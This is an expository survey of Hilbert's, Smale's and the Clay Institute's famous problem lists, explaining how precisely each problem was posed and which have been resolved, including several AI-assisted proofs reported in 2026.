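In problem 4, Hilbert called for the "construction and systematic treatment" of all geometries that keep most of Euclid's axioms and in which a straight line is still a shortest path, but he didn't say when a treatment would be complete. Hermann Minkowski had already built some of these geometries. One example measures distance as a taxi does on a street grid, so a point three blocks east and four blocks north is seven blocks away instead of five. A straight line is still a shortest path, though no longer the only one.

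Problem 23, to develop the calculus of variations further, was open-ended on purpose. Hilbert wanted to close with a general problem because he thought this branch of mathematics was undervalued. Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert didn't urge the same for every branch.

Problem 6, on the axioms of physics, is open-ended, but it includes a specific task. Citing Ludwig Boltzmann's work, Hilbert asked mathematicians to develop the "limiting processes" that lead from atoms to the motion of continuous matter. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) did this for one kind of gas in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, and Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026 partly for this work.

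The derivation starts with N hard balls of diameter ε that move in straight lines and bounce off each other according to Newton's laws. It then has two steps, which Kenig (2026) sets out in detail in *On particles and waves*.

In the first step, the number of balls N grows and their size ε shrinks while Nε² stays fixed, which keeps the rate of collisions constant. The share of space the balls fill is proportional to Nε³, so it falls towards zero and the gas becomes extremely thin. In the limit, the statistics of the balls follow an equation Boltzmann introduced in 1872, which describes how many balls are at each place with each velocity.

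Boltzmann's equation assumes that two particles about to collide are statistically independent. This is hard to justify, because particles that have already met, directly or through others, may meet again. Oscar Lanford had proved the first step for times too short for repeated collisions to matter much. Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma proved it for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. They first treated balls in unlimited space, where the balls eventually spread out and stop colliding. They then treated a finite box, where collisions never stop, and showed that repeated collisions have a negligible effect on independence.

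In the second step, the collision rate goes to infinity and Boltzmann's equation turns into the standard equations of fluid flow. Speeding up the collisions is equivalent to following the original gas for longer and longer, so Lanford's result, which holds only for short times, was not enough.

The result assumes that a suitable solution of Boltzmann's equation exists, and it applies only to a thin gas of hard balls. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the limit describes a rescaled gas instead of a true fluid. It calls for a theory that covers all densities and for a derivation that doesn't use Boltzmann's equation. The point about density is stronger, since molecules in a liquid are packed closely together. Avoiding Boltzmann's equation goes beyond what Hilbert asked for, because he named Boltzmann's work as the starting point. Mathematicians have made some progress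 on a direct derivation, but according to Kenig only with extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces.

Hilbert also suggested going the other way, from axioms for continuous matter to the motion of rigid bodies. He wanted mathematicians to study every logically possible physical theory, a task nobody could finish, and to check that each new axiom was compatible with the old ones.

### Problems that were misstated or reinterpreted

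Problem 12 is to generalize Kronecker's theorem about the "abelian" extensions of the rational numbers, those whose symmetries can be applied in any order with the same result. Hilbert described Kronecker's conjecture for the next simplest case, the imaginary quadratic fields, and expected a proof "without very great difficulty".

The Simons Foundation reports that Hilbert's statement of this problem contained mistakes that probably delayed progress. He appears to have overestimated what one family of functions can do, and a corrected version needed further functions. Teiji Takagi, who had studied with Hilbert, proved that version in 1920. Work on the problem nevertheless helped create class field theory, now a central part of number theory.

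Problem 13 asks whether the general equation of degree seven can be solved using functions of only two variables. Substitutions reduce the equation to f⁷ + xf³ + yf² + zf + 1 = 0, so its solution f depends on three variables, x, y and z. Some functions of three variables can be built from functions of two. For example, xyz is xy multiplied by z. Hilbert expected that f could not be built this way, even from arbitrary continuous functions.

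Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved him wrong in 1957. On any bounded region, every continuous function of three variables can be written as

F(x, y, z) = g₁(a₁(x) + b₁(y) + c₁(z)) + … + g₇(a₇(x) + b₇(y) + c₇(z)),

where every g, a, b and c is a continuous function of one variable. Addition is then the only function of two variables needed.

The 1957 theorem answers the question as Hilbert worded it, but mathematicians have since reopened it. The functions in the theorem's formula can be very jagged, while the solution of a polynomial equation is an algebraic function, so it is natural to ask whether algebraic functions of two variables are enough. According to the Simons Foundation, Arnold's work contains hints that he and Kolmogorov also thought Hilbert was after something more general. Hilbert's text also supports a narrower choice of functions. He wrote that he had proved that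 some analytic functions of three variables cannot be built from functions of two. The 1957 theorem would contradict him if he meant all continuous functions of two variables, so he presumably meant analytic ones.

Problem 5 concerns Lie groups, which are continuous families of transformations such as the rotations of a sphere. Sophus Lie had assumed that the functions describing them were smooth enough for calculus, and Hilbert asked whether this follows from the other assumptions. In the early 1950s Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin proved that any group that locally looks like ordinary space is a Lie group.

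Their theorem is about the group alone, but Hilbert's transformations also act on a space. The Hilbert–Smith conjecture is a broader version that covers a much wider class of groups. It says that any such group must be a Lie group if it acts on a smooth or merely continuous space and no two of its elements act in the same way. John Pardon proved this for three-dimensional spaces in 2013, but it is open in higher dimensions. He won a Fields Medal in 2026, and the citation given by Mathematics Münster includes his work on group actions in three dimensions. Hilbert also asked how much of Lie's theory holds without differentiability, a question that Grattan-Guinness considered far from a general answer in 2000.

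### The wrong proof of problem 21

Problem 21 is about differential equations whose solutions change when one follows them around a special point. For example, y′ = y/(2z) has the solution y = √z. If z moves once around 0, √z becomes −√z. With several functions and several special points, a loop around each point mixes the functions in its own way, and these changes together are called the monodromy. Hilbert asked for a proof that an equation of a type called Fuchsian exists for every choice of special points and monodromy.

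Josip Plemelj published a proof in 1908. He correctly found systems of equations with the required monodromy whose solutions grow no faster than a power of 1/z near each special point (taken as z = 0). In a Fuchsian system, the coefficients must also grow no faster than 1/z. For example, in the system u′ = v/z², v′ = 0, the solutions v = c and u = d − c/z grow slowly enough, but the coefficient 1/z² grows too fast. Plemelj's argument that one can always convert a system of the first kind into a Fuchsian one had a gap, and Bolibrukh's counterexample showed that the gap cannot be closed.

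Hilbert's wording partly explains the uncertainty about what Plemelj achieved. Hilbert asked for an equation "of the Fuchsian class" but specified only how fast its solutions may grow. Plemelj's systems meet that condition. Under the modern definition of a Fuchsian system, the answer to Hilbert's problem is no, and this is the version counted as resolved today.

A count made in 1980 would also have listed problem 21 as solved, but with the opposite of today's answer. A completion rate counts the problems that mathematicians accept as solved at the time, and the mistake about problem 21 went unnoticed for 82 years.

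### A solution without consensus

Hermann Schubert counted geometric figures by moving them into convenient positions. To find how many lines in space meet four given lines, for example, he moved the given lines so that the first two crossed at a point P and the last two at a point Q. The only lines that then meet all four are the line through P and Q and the line where the plane of the first pair cuts the plane of the second. Schubert concluded that the answer is also two for four lines in general position, if one allows complex solutions and counts coinciding ones separately.

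The method assumes that no solutions appear or vanish during the move, which is not always true. In problem 15, Hilbert asked mathematicians to establish Schubert's numbers rigorously and determine exactly when they are valid. Bartel van der Waerden supplied a topological foundation around 1930, but a general foundation does not by itself confirm each of Schubert's numbers. Haibao Duan and Xuezhi Zhao published work in 2020 that may complete the task, though the Simons Foundation reports no consensus on whether it does. The problem's status is hard to settle partly because Hilbert never said whether he wanted a sound method, a check of Schubert's results, or both.

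### Problems solved in one setting and open in wider ones

Problem 9 is to generalize a rule about squares. For example, 5 is a square modulo 11, because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11. It follows from the rule that 11 is a square modulo 5, and 11 does leave the same remainder as 1² when divided by 5. Emil Artin's law of the 1920s covers the power-residue laws that Hilbert described. Mathematicians now also want laws for field extensions that are not abelian, and they are far from finding them all.

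Problem 11 asks about quadratic equations over number fields, with solutions in either fractions or whole numbers of the field. Helmut Hasse dealt with the fractions in 1924, but whole numbers are harder. For example, the equation x² + 11y² = 3 has the solution x = y = ½ but no solution in ordinary whole numbers.

Ennio De Giorgi and John Nash answered problem 19 for a single unknown function. De Giorgi later found that for several unknown functions, the solutions need not be smooth. Problem 20 doesn't define what counts as a solution, so each new definition or new kind of boundary condition can reopen the question.

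Problem 22 is about describing a curve with functions of one parameter, as x = cos t and y = sin t describe the circle x² + y² = 1. Henri Poincaré and Paul Koebe proved the main theorem in 1907. Hilbert also asked about relations among three or more variables, for which the theory is less complete. Lipman Bers, quoted by the Simons Foundation, wrote in 1974 that each generation of mathematicians "rethinks and reworks" the solutions of its predecessors.

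### Is vagueness a merit or a fault?

Jeremy Gray told the Simons Foundation that if he were "Hilbert's lawyer", he would say Hilbert's loose questions are "vague for a purpose". Scientific American first compares the list to a term paper written at the last minute, but later takes a similar view. Nobody knows in advance whether an unsolved problem is the right question, and some of Hilbert's problems were valuable because they led people to a better one.

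Problem 6 is the best evidence for this. According to Kenig, the first step from atoms to fluids could not become a clear mathematical question until Harold Grad, decades after Hilbert's lecture, specified how the number and size of the particles should be related. A list of only precise questions would have had to leave it out. This doesn't justify the vagueness of problem 23, because Hilbert could have asked a precise question about the calculus of variations, as he did in problem 19.

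Grattan-Guinness objects that Hilbert did not distinguish problems from research programmes, and singles out problems 2, 6, 15 and 23. A programme can make progress for a century without ever being finished, and people can disagree about whether the same theorems make it a success. Hilbert's own advice is closer to this objection than to Gray's defence, since he wrote that anyone who looks for methods without a definite problem in mind "seeks for the most part in vain".

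The precise problems also led to new theory. Work on problem 10 established a lasting connection between equations and computation, and research on invariants continued after Nagata's counterexample to problem 14. A problem therefore did not have to be vague to be fruitful. Vagueness was useful mainly where the concepts needed for a precise statement did not exist yet.

### How many problems had a closure criterion in 1900

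One can estimate this from Hilbert's text by asking whether a reader in 1900 could have recognised a complete answer. The table sorts the entries by that test and shows how many in each group the Simons Foundation counts as resolved.

| Closure criterion in 1900 | Problems | Share of list | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole entry | 1, 3, 7, 10, 13, 14, 17, 19, 21 | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6 |
| For part of the entry | 2, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 16, 18, 22 | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 |
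| None | 4, 6, 15, 20, 23 | 5 of 23 (22%) | 0 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Problem 1 is a yes-or-no question, but set theory had no agreed axioms in 1900. A reader at that time could have recognised the procedure that problem 10 asks for, but not a proof that none exists. Moving problems 1 and 10 to the middle row lowers the first share to 30%. Problem 18 is in the middle row because Hilbert asked about packing solids in general, such as spheres and regular tetrahedra, and Hales's theorem covers only spheres.

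The first row has by far the best record. The foundation counts every problem in it as resolved except 1, 13 and 19, and each of those has at least a proof of independence or an answer to the question as worded. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of precise problems, because it is easier to see what would count as an answer once somebody has found one. A clear criterion also doesn't guarantee a solution, since the two conjectures about pairs of primes in problem 8 are still open.

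## Smale's 18 problems after 28 years

In the early 1990s the International Mathematical Union set up a committee to mark the turn of the century in a way worthy of Hilbert. One of its members, Vladimir Arnold, made the request to mathematicians that prompted Smale's list. Smale replied with a lecture in Toronto in June 1997, at a conference for Arnold's 60th birthday, and published it the following spring. His list may be the only one written explicitly in reply to Arnold. Shipman (1998), in *Smale's list of mathematical problems for the next century*, expected Arnold to combine many replies into something comparable with Hilbert's list, because Smale had covered only areas he knew.

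The narrowness was deliberate, because Smale's second criterion was personal acquaintance with the problem. He added, "I have not found it easy." In 1955 he thought he had proved the Poincaré conjecture in three dimensions, until he realised that his proof used no assumption about the space. In 1960 he proved it for spaces of more than four dimensions. He also supervised doctoral theses on problems 11 and 12.

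Smale's third criterion was importance for the coming century. He believed that algorithms would become objects of study in their own right, as geometric spaces had in the 20th century. Six of his problems (3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 17) concern how much computation a task requires.

Smale's first criterion, a simple statement that is "best even with a yes or no answer", makes his list easier to audit than Hilbert's. Sixteen of the 18 problems (89%) are yes-or-no questions, all except problems 8 and 18. Only nine of Hilbert's 23 problems had a criterion for when the whole problem was settled.

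| No. | What Smale asked | Status in late 2026 | Date and main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Computer-checked proof, not yet digested | November 2026 |
| 2 | Is the Poincaré conjecture true? | Resolved: yes | Perelman, 2003 |
| 3 | Does P equal NP? | Open | None |
| 4 | Does a polynomial that takes few steps to build have few whole-number zeros? | Open | None |
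| 5 | Can one decide in exponential time whether an equation in x and y has a whole-number solution? | Open | None |
| 6 | Do n orbiting bodies have only finitely many rigidly rotating arrangements? | Partly resolved | Hampton and Moeckel, 2006; Albouy and Kaloshin, 2012 |
| 7 | Can one quickly find N almost optimally spread points on a sphere? | Open | None |
| 8 | Add price changes to the theory of economic equilibrium | No agreed answer | Gjerstad, 2013; Lindgren, 2022 |
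| 9 | Can one test linear inequalities in a number of steps that depends only on their size? | Claimed: yes; unconfirmed | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| 10 | Does the closing lemma hold for very smooth changes? | Partly resolved | Pugh, 1967; Asaoka and Irie, 2016 |
| 11 | Are typical one-dimensional systems hyperbolic? | Real case resolved (yes), complex case open | Kozlovski, Shen and van Strien, 2007 |
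| 12 | Do typical smooth maps commute only with their own iterates? | Partly resolved | Bonatti, Crovisier and Wilkinson, 2009 |
| 13 | Is the number of limit cycles at most a power of the degree? | Open | None |
| 14 | Do Lorenz's equations behave like their geometric model? | Resolved: yes | Tucker, 2002 |
| 15 | Do the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions? | Claimed: no; unconfirmed | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026 |
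| 16 | Is the Jacobian conjecture true? | Resolved: no | Alpöge, July 2026 |
| 17 | Can one solve polynomial systems quickly on average? | Resolved: yes | Beltrán and Pardo, 2008; Lairez, 2016 |
| 18 | What are the limits of intelligence? | Ill-posed | None possible |

### The Lorenz attractor

In 1963 Edward Lorenz used a computer to study three equations that came from a model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = 28x − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − 8z/3.

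Most solutions end up in a butterfly-shaped region, where they circle one wing and then the other in an irregular order. John Guckenheimer, Robert Williams and James Yorke built a geometric model with the same apparent behaviour and proved that the model is chaotic, but nobody had proved that the equations themselves are.

More computing could not close the gap, because nearby solutions move apart by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time. A rounding error in the 16th decimal place becomes as large as the solution after about 40 units. Smale called this paradoxical, because the property under study makes the computed evidence for it unreliable.

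Warwick Tucker announced a proof in 1999 and published it in full in 2002. He cut the butterfly with the horizontal plane z = 27 and followed solutions from one crossing of the plane to the next, which turned the flow into a map of the plane to itself. His program handled rounding with interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores a lower and an upper bound in place of each number, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. For example, √2 becomes the interval from 1.41 to 1.42. Squaring that interval gives 1.9881 to 2.0164, which contains 2.

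Tucker covered the relevant part of the plane with small rectangles and had the program compute a region guaranteed to contain the place where each one lands. Every rectangle landed inside the covered part, so no solution that starts there can escape. The program also assigned each rectangle a narrow cone of directions. It checked that the map sends each cone into the cone at the landing place and stretches distances along the directions inside it over repeated returns. Trapping and stretching together make the geometric model chaotic.

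The method fails near the origin, where the equations have an equilibrium. A solution that passes a small distance δ from the surface leading into the equilibrium takes about ln(1/δ)/11.8 units of time to get away. This time grows without limit as δ shrinks, so no finite computation can follow all such solutions. Tucker therefore stopped the program at the edge of a small cube around the origin. Inside the cube, he changed coordinates so that the equations became almost linear, and bounded the remaining error by mathematical argument.

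The proof relies on a computer program, so a bug could invalidate it. Fabian Immler formally verified the numerical part in 2018, which removes most of that doubt.

### Solving polynomial systems

Twenty quadratic equations in 20 unknowns have 4,620 coefficients and usually 1,048,576 complex solutions. In problem 17, Smale asked for an algorithm that finds one solution approximately, in an average time bounded by a power of the number of coefficients. "Approximately" means that the algorithm reaches a point from which Newton's method, the standard way of improving a guess, roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step.

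The usual approach starts with a system g that has a known solution and gradually changes it into the target system f, through the mixtures (1 − t)g + tf. The solution moves as t goes from 0 to 1, and Newton's method tracks it. The steps must be tiny wherever a small change in the coefficients moves the solution a long way, so the running time depends on the choice of g. Smale and Mike Shub had proved that good starting systems exist for every combination of degrees, but their proof didn't show how to find them.

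Carlos Beltrán and Luis Miguel Pardo found a way in 2008, by choosing the start at random. Their algorithm finds the solution before completing the system, because choosing a random system and then solving it would be circular. It first solves a random set of linear equations, which is easy, and takes the result as the known solution. It then adds random higher-degree terms that vanish at that point. The resulting system and solution have the same probability distribution as a random system paired with one of its solutions chosen at random, and on average such a start is good enough.

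This algorithm needs random choices. In 2011, Peter Bürgisser and Felipe Cucker published one that doesn't, but its average running time was slightly more than polynomial, with an exponent that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the input size. In 2016, Pierre Lairez found a way to do without random choices and keep the average running time polynomial. Since the average is over random systems, the coefficients of f are random numbers, and Lairez used their later digits in place of the random choices.

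Smale used "uniform" to mean only that one algorithm should work for all degrees, so the 2008 result already answers his question. On that reading, the problem was solved ten years after the list appeared, or 18 years after if a solution may not use random choices.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Four of the problems received a proof, a disproof or a claim of one in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge announced results on both on 20 November, the Navier–Stokes one with Tristan Buckmaster. Their joint claim covers Smale's version of the equation, which has no outside force.

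Alpöge had already settled problem 16, the Jacobian conjecture, in July. It concerns polynomial maps, which take n complex numbers to n others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near a point. Where it is nonzero, the map can be reversed locally, as Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is nonzero everywhere can also be reversed as a whole.

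The conjecture would be false without the restriction to polynomials. The map that takes (x, y) to (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ) has determinant 1 everywhere, but it has no inverse because it sends (x, y) and (x + 2πi, y) to the same point. Ludwig Kraus stated the conjecture for two variables in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it for any number of variables in 1939, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

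Alpöge found a counterexample in three variables with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the map takes (x, y, z) to the three numbers

u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is always −2. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which a reader can check by hand. Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman checked the example, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026). Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in any higher dimension.

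The two-variable conjecture is still open. SciTechDaily reports that computations have confirmed it for polynomials of degree up to 100. In September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, welcomed a new proof for a special class of maps. The table counts problem 16 as resolved because Smale asked whether every such map, in any number of variables, must be one to one, and a single counterexample answers that question. A strict judge might call the problem partly resolved, since specialists had long treated two variables as a separate question and some already doubted the conjecture for three or more.

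### Linear programming

A linear program is an optimisation problem whose constraints are linear inequalities. In problem 9, Smale asked for a fast way to tell whether the constraints can all be satisfied at once. For example, x ≤ 1, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≥ 2 cannot. Leonid Khachiyan and Narendra Karmarkar had found algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of the input. But the number of arithmetic steps these algorithms take grows with the number of digits in the coefficients, so it has no bound for real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The number of steps in George Dantzig's simplex method can be bounded regardless of digits, but Victor Klee and George Minty had constructed cases in which the method is exponentially slow.

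A "strongly polynomial" algorithm would avoid both faults, because its number of arithmetic steps would depend only on how many variables and inequalities there are. Éva Tardos had found one for inequalities with small whole-number coefficients on the variables. In October 2026, specialists were still finding such algorithms for more special cases, as in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026).

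On 24 November OpenAI added a claimed solution for all linear programs to its public collection of mathematical papers. The company warns that these manuscripts still need checking, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Even a correct proof might need an extra step to answer Smale's question, which was about real numbers. Smale defined strongly polynomial algorithms over the fractions and described the question about them as similar to his own. An algorithm that works for all fractions will probably work for all real numbers, but that does not follow automatically.

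The list's history is a reason to wait for the checks, because established mathematicians have published or announced wrong arguments on at least five of the 18 problems. Poincaré did so on problem 2, René Thom on problem 10, two of Smale's doctoral students on problem 11, Henri Dulac and others on problem 13, and Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner on problem 16.

### Problems settled in part

Problem 6 is about planets or stars that circle their common centre without changing their arrangement. Three bodies have five such arrangements, called relative equilibria. Leonhard Euler found three, with the bodies in a line, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange found two, with the bodies at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The Trojan asteroids form such a triangle with the Sun and Jupiter. Smale asked whether the number of relative equilibria is finite for any number of bodies and any positive masses.

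When Smale wrote his list, nobody knew the answer for four bodies. Marshall Hampton and Richard Moeckel proved in 2006 that the number of arrangements is finite, between 32 and 8,472. In 2012 Alain Albouy and Vadim Kaloshin proved that it is also finite for five bodies in almost all cases, leaving open only those where the masses satisfy certain equations. Their proof supposes that there are infinitely many arrangements, which would then form a continuous curve when the coordinates are allowed to be complex numbers. Towards the ends of this curve, some distances between bodies shrink to zero or grow without limit. Albouy and Kaloshin showed that each way this could happen requires a special relation between the masses.

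The problem remains open in general for six or more bodies. Any proof that the number of arrangements is finite will have to use the assumption that all the masses are positive, because Gareth Roberts found in 1999 that five bodies can have infinitely many arrangements if one mass is negative.

Progress on the closing lemma (problem 10) and problem 12 is blocked by how strictly Smale defines a "small" change to a map. An easier version requires only the change and its slope to be small, while Smale's also requires a small second derivative, third derivative and so on, up to any chosen order. Suppose a change affects only a strip of width 0.01. If its slope must stay below 0.001, it can move a point by about 0.00001. If its second derivative must also stay below 0.001, the limit is about 0.0000001, and each further derivative lowers it by another factor of 100. To close an orbit that almost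 returns to its starting point, the change has to bridge the remaining gap without disturbing the orbit's points in between. Pugh proved in 1967 that this is possible in the easier version.

Masahiro Asaoka and Kei Irie proved the version with all derivatives in 2016 for Hamiltonian maps of surfaces, which are a class of area-preserving maps. Instead of repairing a particular orbit, they used an infinite list of numbers computed from a map's periodic orbits, whose long-run growth depends on a certain volume. A small push inside a region U changes the volume, so some of the numbers must change. If no periodic orbit entered U at any strength of the push, the numbers would stay the same, so at some strength a periodic orbit must pass through U. The argument does not extend to general maps, which don't preserve area and have no such list.

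Problem 12 is about maps that commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Every map commutes with its iterates, the maps made by applying it repeatedly. A rotation of a circle also commutes with all other rotations, which is a form of extra symmetry. Smale asked whether a small change to a map can always destroy such symmetry. His student Nancy Kopell had proved that it can for maps of a circle. In 2009, Christian Bonatti, Sylvain Crovisier and Amie Wilkinson proved it for every compact space, but only when a change counts as small if it barely alters the map's values and slopes. Smale had also asked whether maps without extra symmetry stay that way under all small enough changes. Bonatti, Crovisier, Wilkinson and Gioia Vago showed that they don't always.

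Problem 11 concerns what happens when a polynomial is applied repeatedly. For example, starting x² − 1 at its critical point 0, where its slope is zero, gives the values 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, a cycle that attracts nearby points. Such behaviour is called hyperbolic and is well understood. Starting x² − 2 at 0 gives 0, −2, 2, 2, 2 and so on, but the point 2 repels nearby points, so this polynomial isn't hyperbolic. Smale asked whether a tiny change in the coefficients can always produce a hyperbolic polynomial.

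Oleg Kozlovski, Weixiao Shen and Sebastian van Strien proved in 2007 that it can for real polynomials, and they also settled Smale's companion question about smooth maps of an interval. The version with complex coefficients is open even for degree 2, where a yes would follow from the well-known conjecture that the Mandelbrot set is locally connected.

### Problems about algorithms that remain open

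Problem 4 compares the number of operations needed to build a polynomial with the number of its whole-number zeros. Starting from 1 and t, three operations build t³ − t, whose zeros are −1, 0 and 1. A polynomial built with k operations has at most 2ᵏ zeros, and Smale asked whether the number of whole-number zeros is bounded by a power of k. No such bound holds for real zeros, because some polynomials have exponentially many relative to k.

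For problem 5, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide the question, let alone one that runs in exponential time. Smale described a related question, whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, as important and unsolved. OpenAI's October 2026 proof, if it holds, shows that no algorithm can, but it does not change the status of problem 5.

Problem 7 asks how to arrange N points that repel each other on a sphere so that their energy is within a constant times log N of the minimum. Smale cited numerical evidence for up to 12,000 points. But his formula for the minimum energy was uncertain by a multiple of N, which is far more than log N, so it could not be used to verify an answer.

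The nearest result to a solution of problem 3, whether P = NP, is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to prove it in November 2026, but it doesn't establish that P and NP differ, as Root.cz points out in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

### The limits of intelligence

Smale began problem 18 by citing the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that computers have limits that human minds do not. Smale doubted that the theorem could establish limits for any kind of intelligence. He called for mathematical models of the brain and the computer that would show how human and artificial intelligence are alike and how they differ.

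He then said a good model should work with approximate inputs, allow for rounding and chance, and account for how long a computation lasts. It should also include learning and continual interaction with its surroundings. He asked one concrete question, whether some form of intelligence can solve general systems of polynomial equations, and linked it to problems 3 and 17.

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen offered a partial answer in 2022 for neural networks trained on digital computers. They proved that for any whole number K above 2, there are tasks for which accurate networks exist, but no training algorithm can find one correct to K digits with probability above one half. For the same tasks, an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits only with unlimited training data, and K − 2 digits with a fixed amount. The result meets several of Smale's requirements, since it allows for approximate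 inputs and for chance. But it applies only to one way of building a machine for certain tasks, and it has no counterpart for the human brain.

A stronger theorem of this kind still wouldn't settle the problem. Smale compared models of intelligence to the theories of physics, several of which coexist and have separate uses. Any theorem about limits would hold for only one model, and a critic could always reply that another model captures intelligence better. Achievements by machines wouldn't settle it either, because proving a famous conjecture, for example, doesn't show the limits of what machines can do. Some lists record problem 18 as unresolved, which implies that an answer could be recognised, but Smale's text gives no way to recognise one.

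Problem 8 has a milder form of the same defect. Economists had a theory of the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, but no accepted account of how prices reach those levels. In a single market, a price that rises in proportion to the shortage can settle where supply equals demand. For example, if buyers want 10 − p units at price p and sellers offer p units, the price settles at 5. With several markets this rule can fail, and Herbert Scarf found an economy of three goods in which prices cycle forever.

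Smale required only that a new model be compatible with the existing theory, and hoped that it would derive price changes from the actions of individuals. Steven Gjerstad's 2013 model fitted data from an experiment with two goods, and Jussi Lindgren proposed another model in 2022. Economists could in principle agree that some model is good enough, so the entry is not ill-posed in the way problem 18 is, but Smale did not say how general a model must be.

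### The overlap with Hilbert and Clay

Problem 1 on Smale's list is also on both Hilbert's and the Clay institute's. Problems 2, 3 and 15 are also on the Clay list, and problem 13 loosely matches one of Hilbert's. Hilbert asked for the largest number of limit cycles at each degree, while Smale asked whether that number is bounded by a fixed power of the degree. If someone proved a lower bound that grows faster than any power of the degree, that would be progress on Hilbert's question, and the answer to Smale's would be no.

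| Results counted as resolved | All 18 | The 5 shared problems | The other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems 2, 14 and 17 (the position in June 2026) | 3 (17%) | 1 (20%) | 2 (15%) |
| Also the Jacobian conjecture | 4 (22%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (23%) |
| Also the Riemann hypothesis | 5 (28%) | 2 (40%) | 3 (23%) |
| Also the claims on problems 9 and 15 | 7 (39%) | 3 (60%) | 4 (31%) |

Until November 2026, it made little difference whether a count included the problems that are on both Smale's and Clay's lists. It now matters more, because two of the year's four results concern these problems. Adding the two lists' totals would count a single proof of the Riemann hypothesis twice.

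Leaving problem 18 out of the denominator raises each rate for the full list by at most two percentage points. Counting the four partly settled problems (6, 10, 11 and 12) as half solved would add 11 points, but part of that credit would be for progress on problems 10 and 11 made before the list appeared.

By the Simons Foundation's classification, two of Hilbert's problems (9%) were resolved after 28 years. Smale's list has four or five. In June 2026 the gap was only one problem, too small to show that Smale's problems were easier or that mathematicians had become faster. The timing is more unusual. If problem 17 is dated to 2008, three of Smale's problems were resolved within ten years of publication, none in the next 17 years, and two between July and November 2026.

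## The seven Millennium Prize Problems and the proofs announced in 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven problems and a $7 million prize fund at the Collège de France in Paris on 24 May 2000 (Clay Mathematics Institute, *The Prize Problems*). It wrote rules for judging solutions. Neither Hilbert nor Smale named anyone to judge solutions to their problems, which is partly why counts of how many have been solved differ.

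Under those rules, the count has stood at one since 2010, when the institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs about two more problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and a disputed partial answer to the Yang–Mills problem.

### What the seven problems ask

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to every complex number s except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from a simple estimate. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than 2 × 10¹⁰, so about its first eight digits are right.

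The Poincaré conjecture is that the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite three-dimensional space without edges in which every loop can shrink to a point. On the surface of a ball, every loop can shrink this way, but on the surface of a doughnut, a loop around the hole cannot.

The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. For example, given 100 positive and negative numbers, a computer can quickly check that a chosen few add up to zero, but the obvious way to find such a group is to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the input's length, and NP is the set for which it can check the evidence for a "yes" in such a time.

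The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − 2. The tangent to this curve at the solution x = 3, y = 5 meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and similar steps give infinitely many solutions in fractions. The curve y² = x³ − x has only three. No method has been proven to tell the two kinds of curve apart in every case, but the conjecture would provide one. Mathematicians count a curve's solutions modulo each prime and combine the counts into a function L(s). The conjecture is that if L(1) is not zero, the curve has finitely many solutions in fractions; if L(1) is zero, the number of times L vanishes there equals the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite set. Mathematicians have proved this when L does not vanish at 1 or vanishes only once.

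The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Topologists use objects called classes to describe the holes in a shape, and some classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomials. William Hodge found a condition that all such classes satisfy. The conjecture is that every class satisfying this condition is a combination of classes that come from these smaller shapes, with fractions allowed as coefficients. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed in the early 1960s that the version with whole-number coefficients is false.

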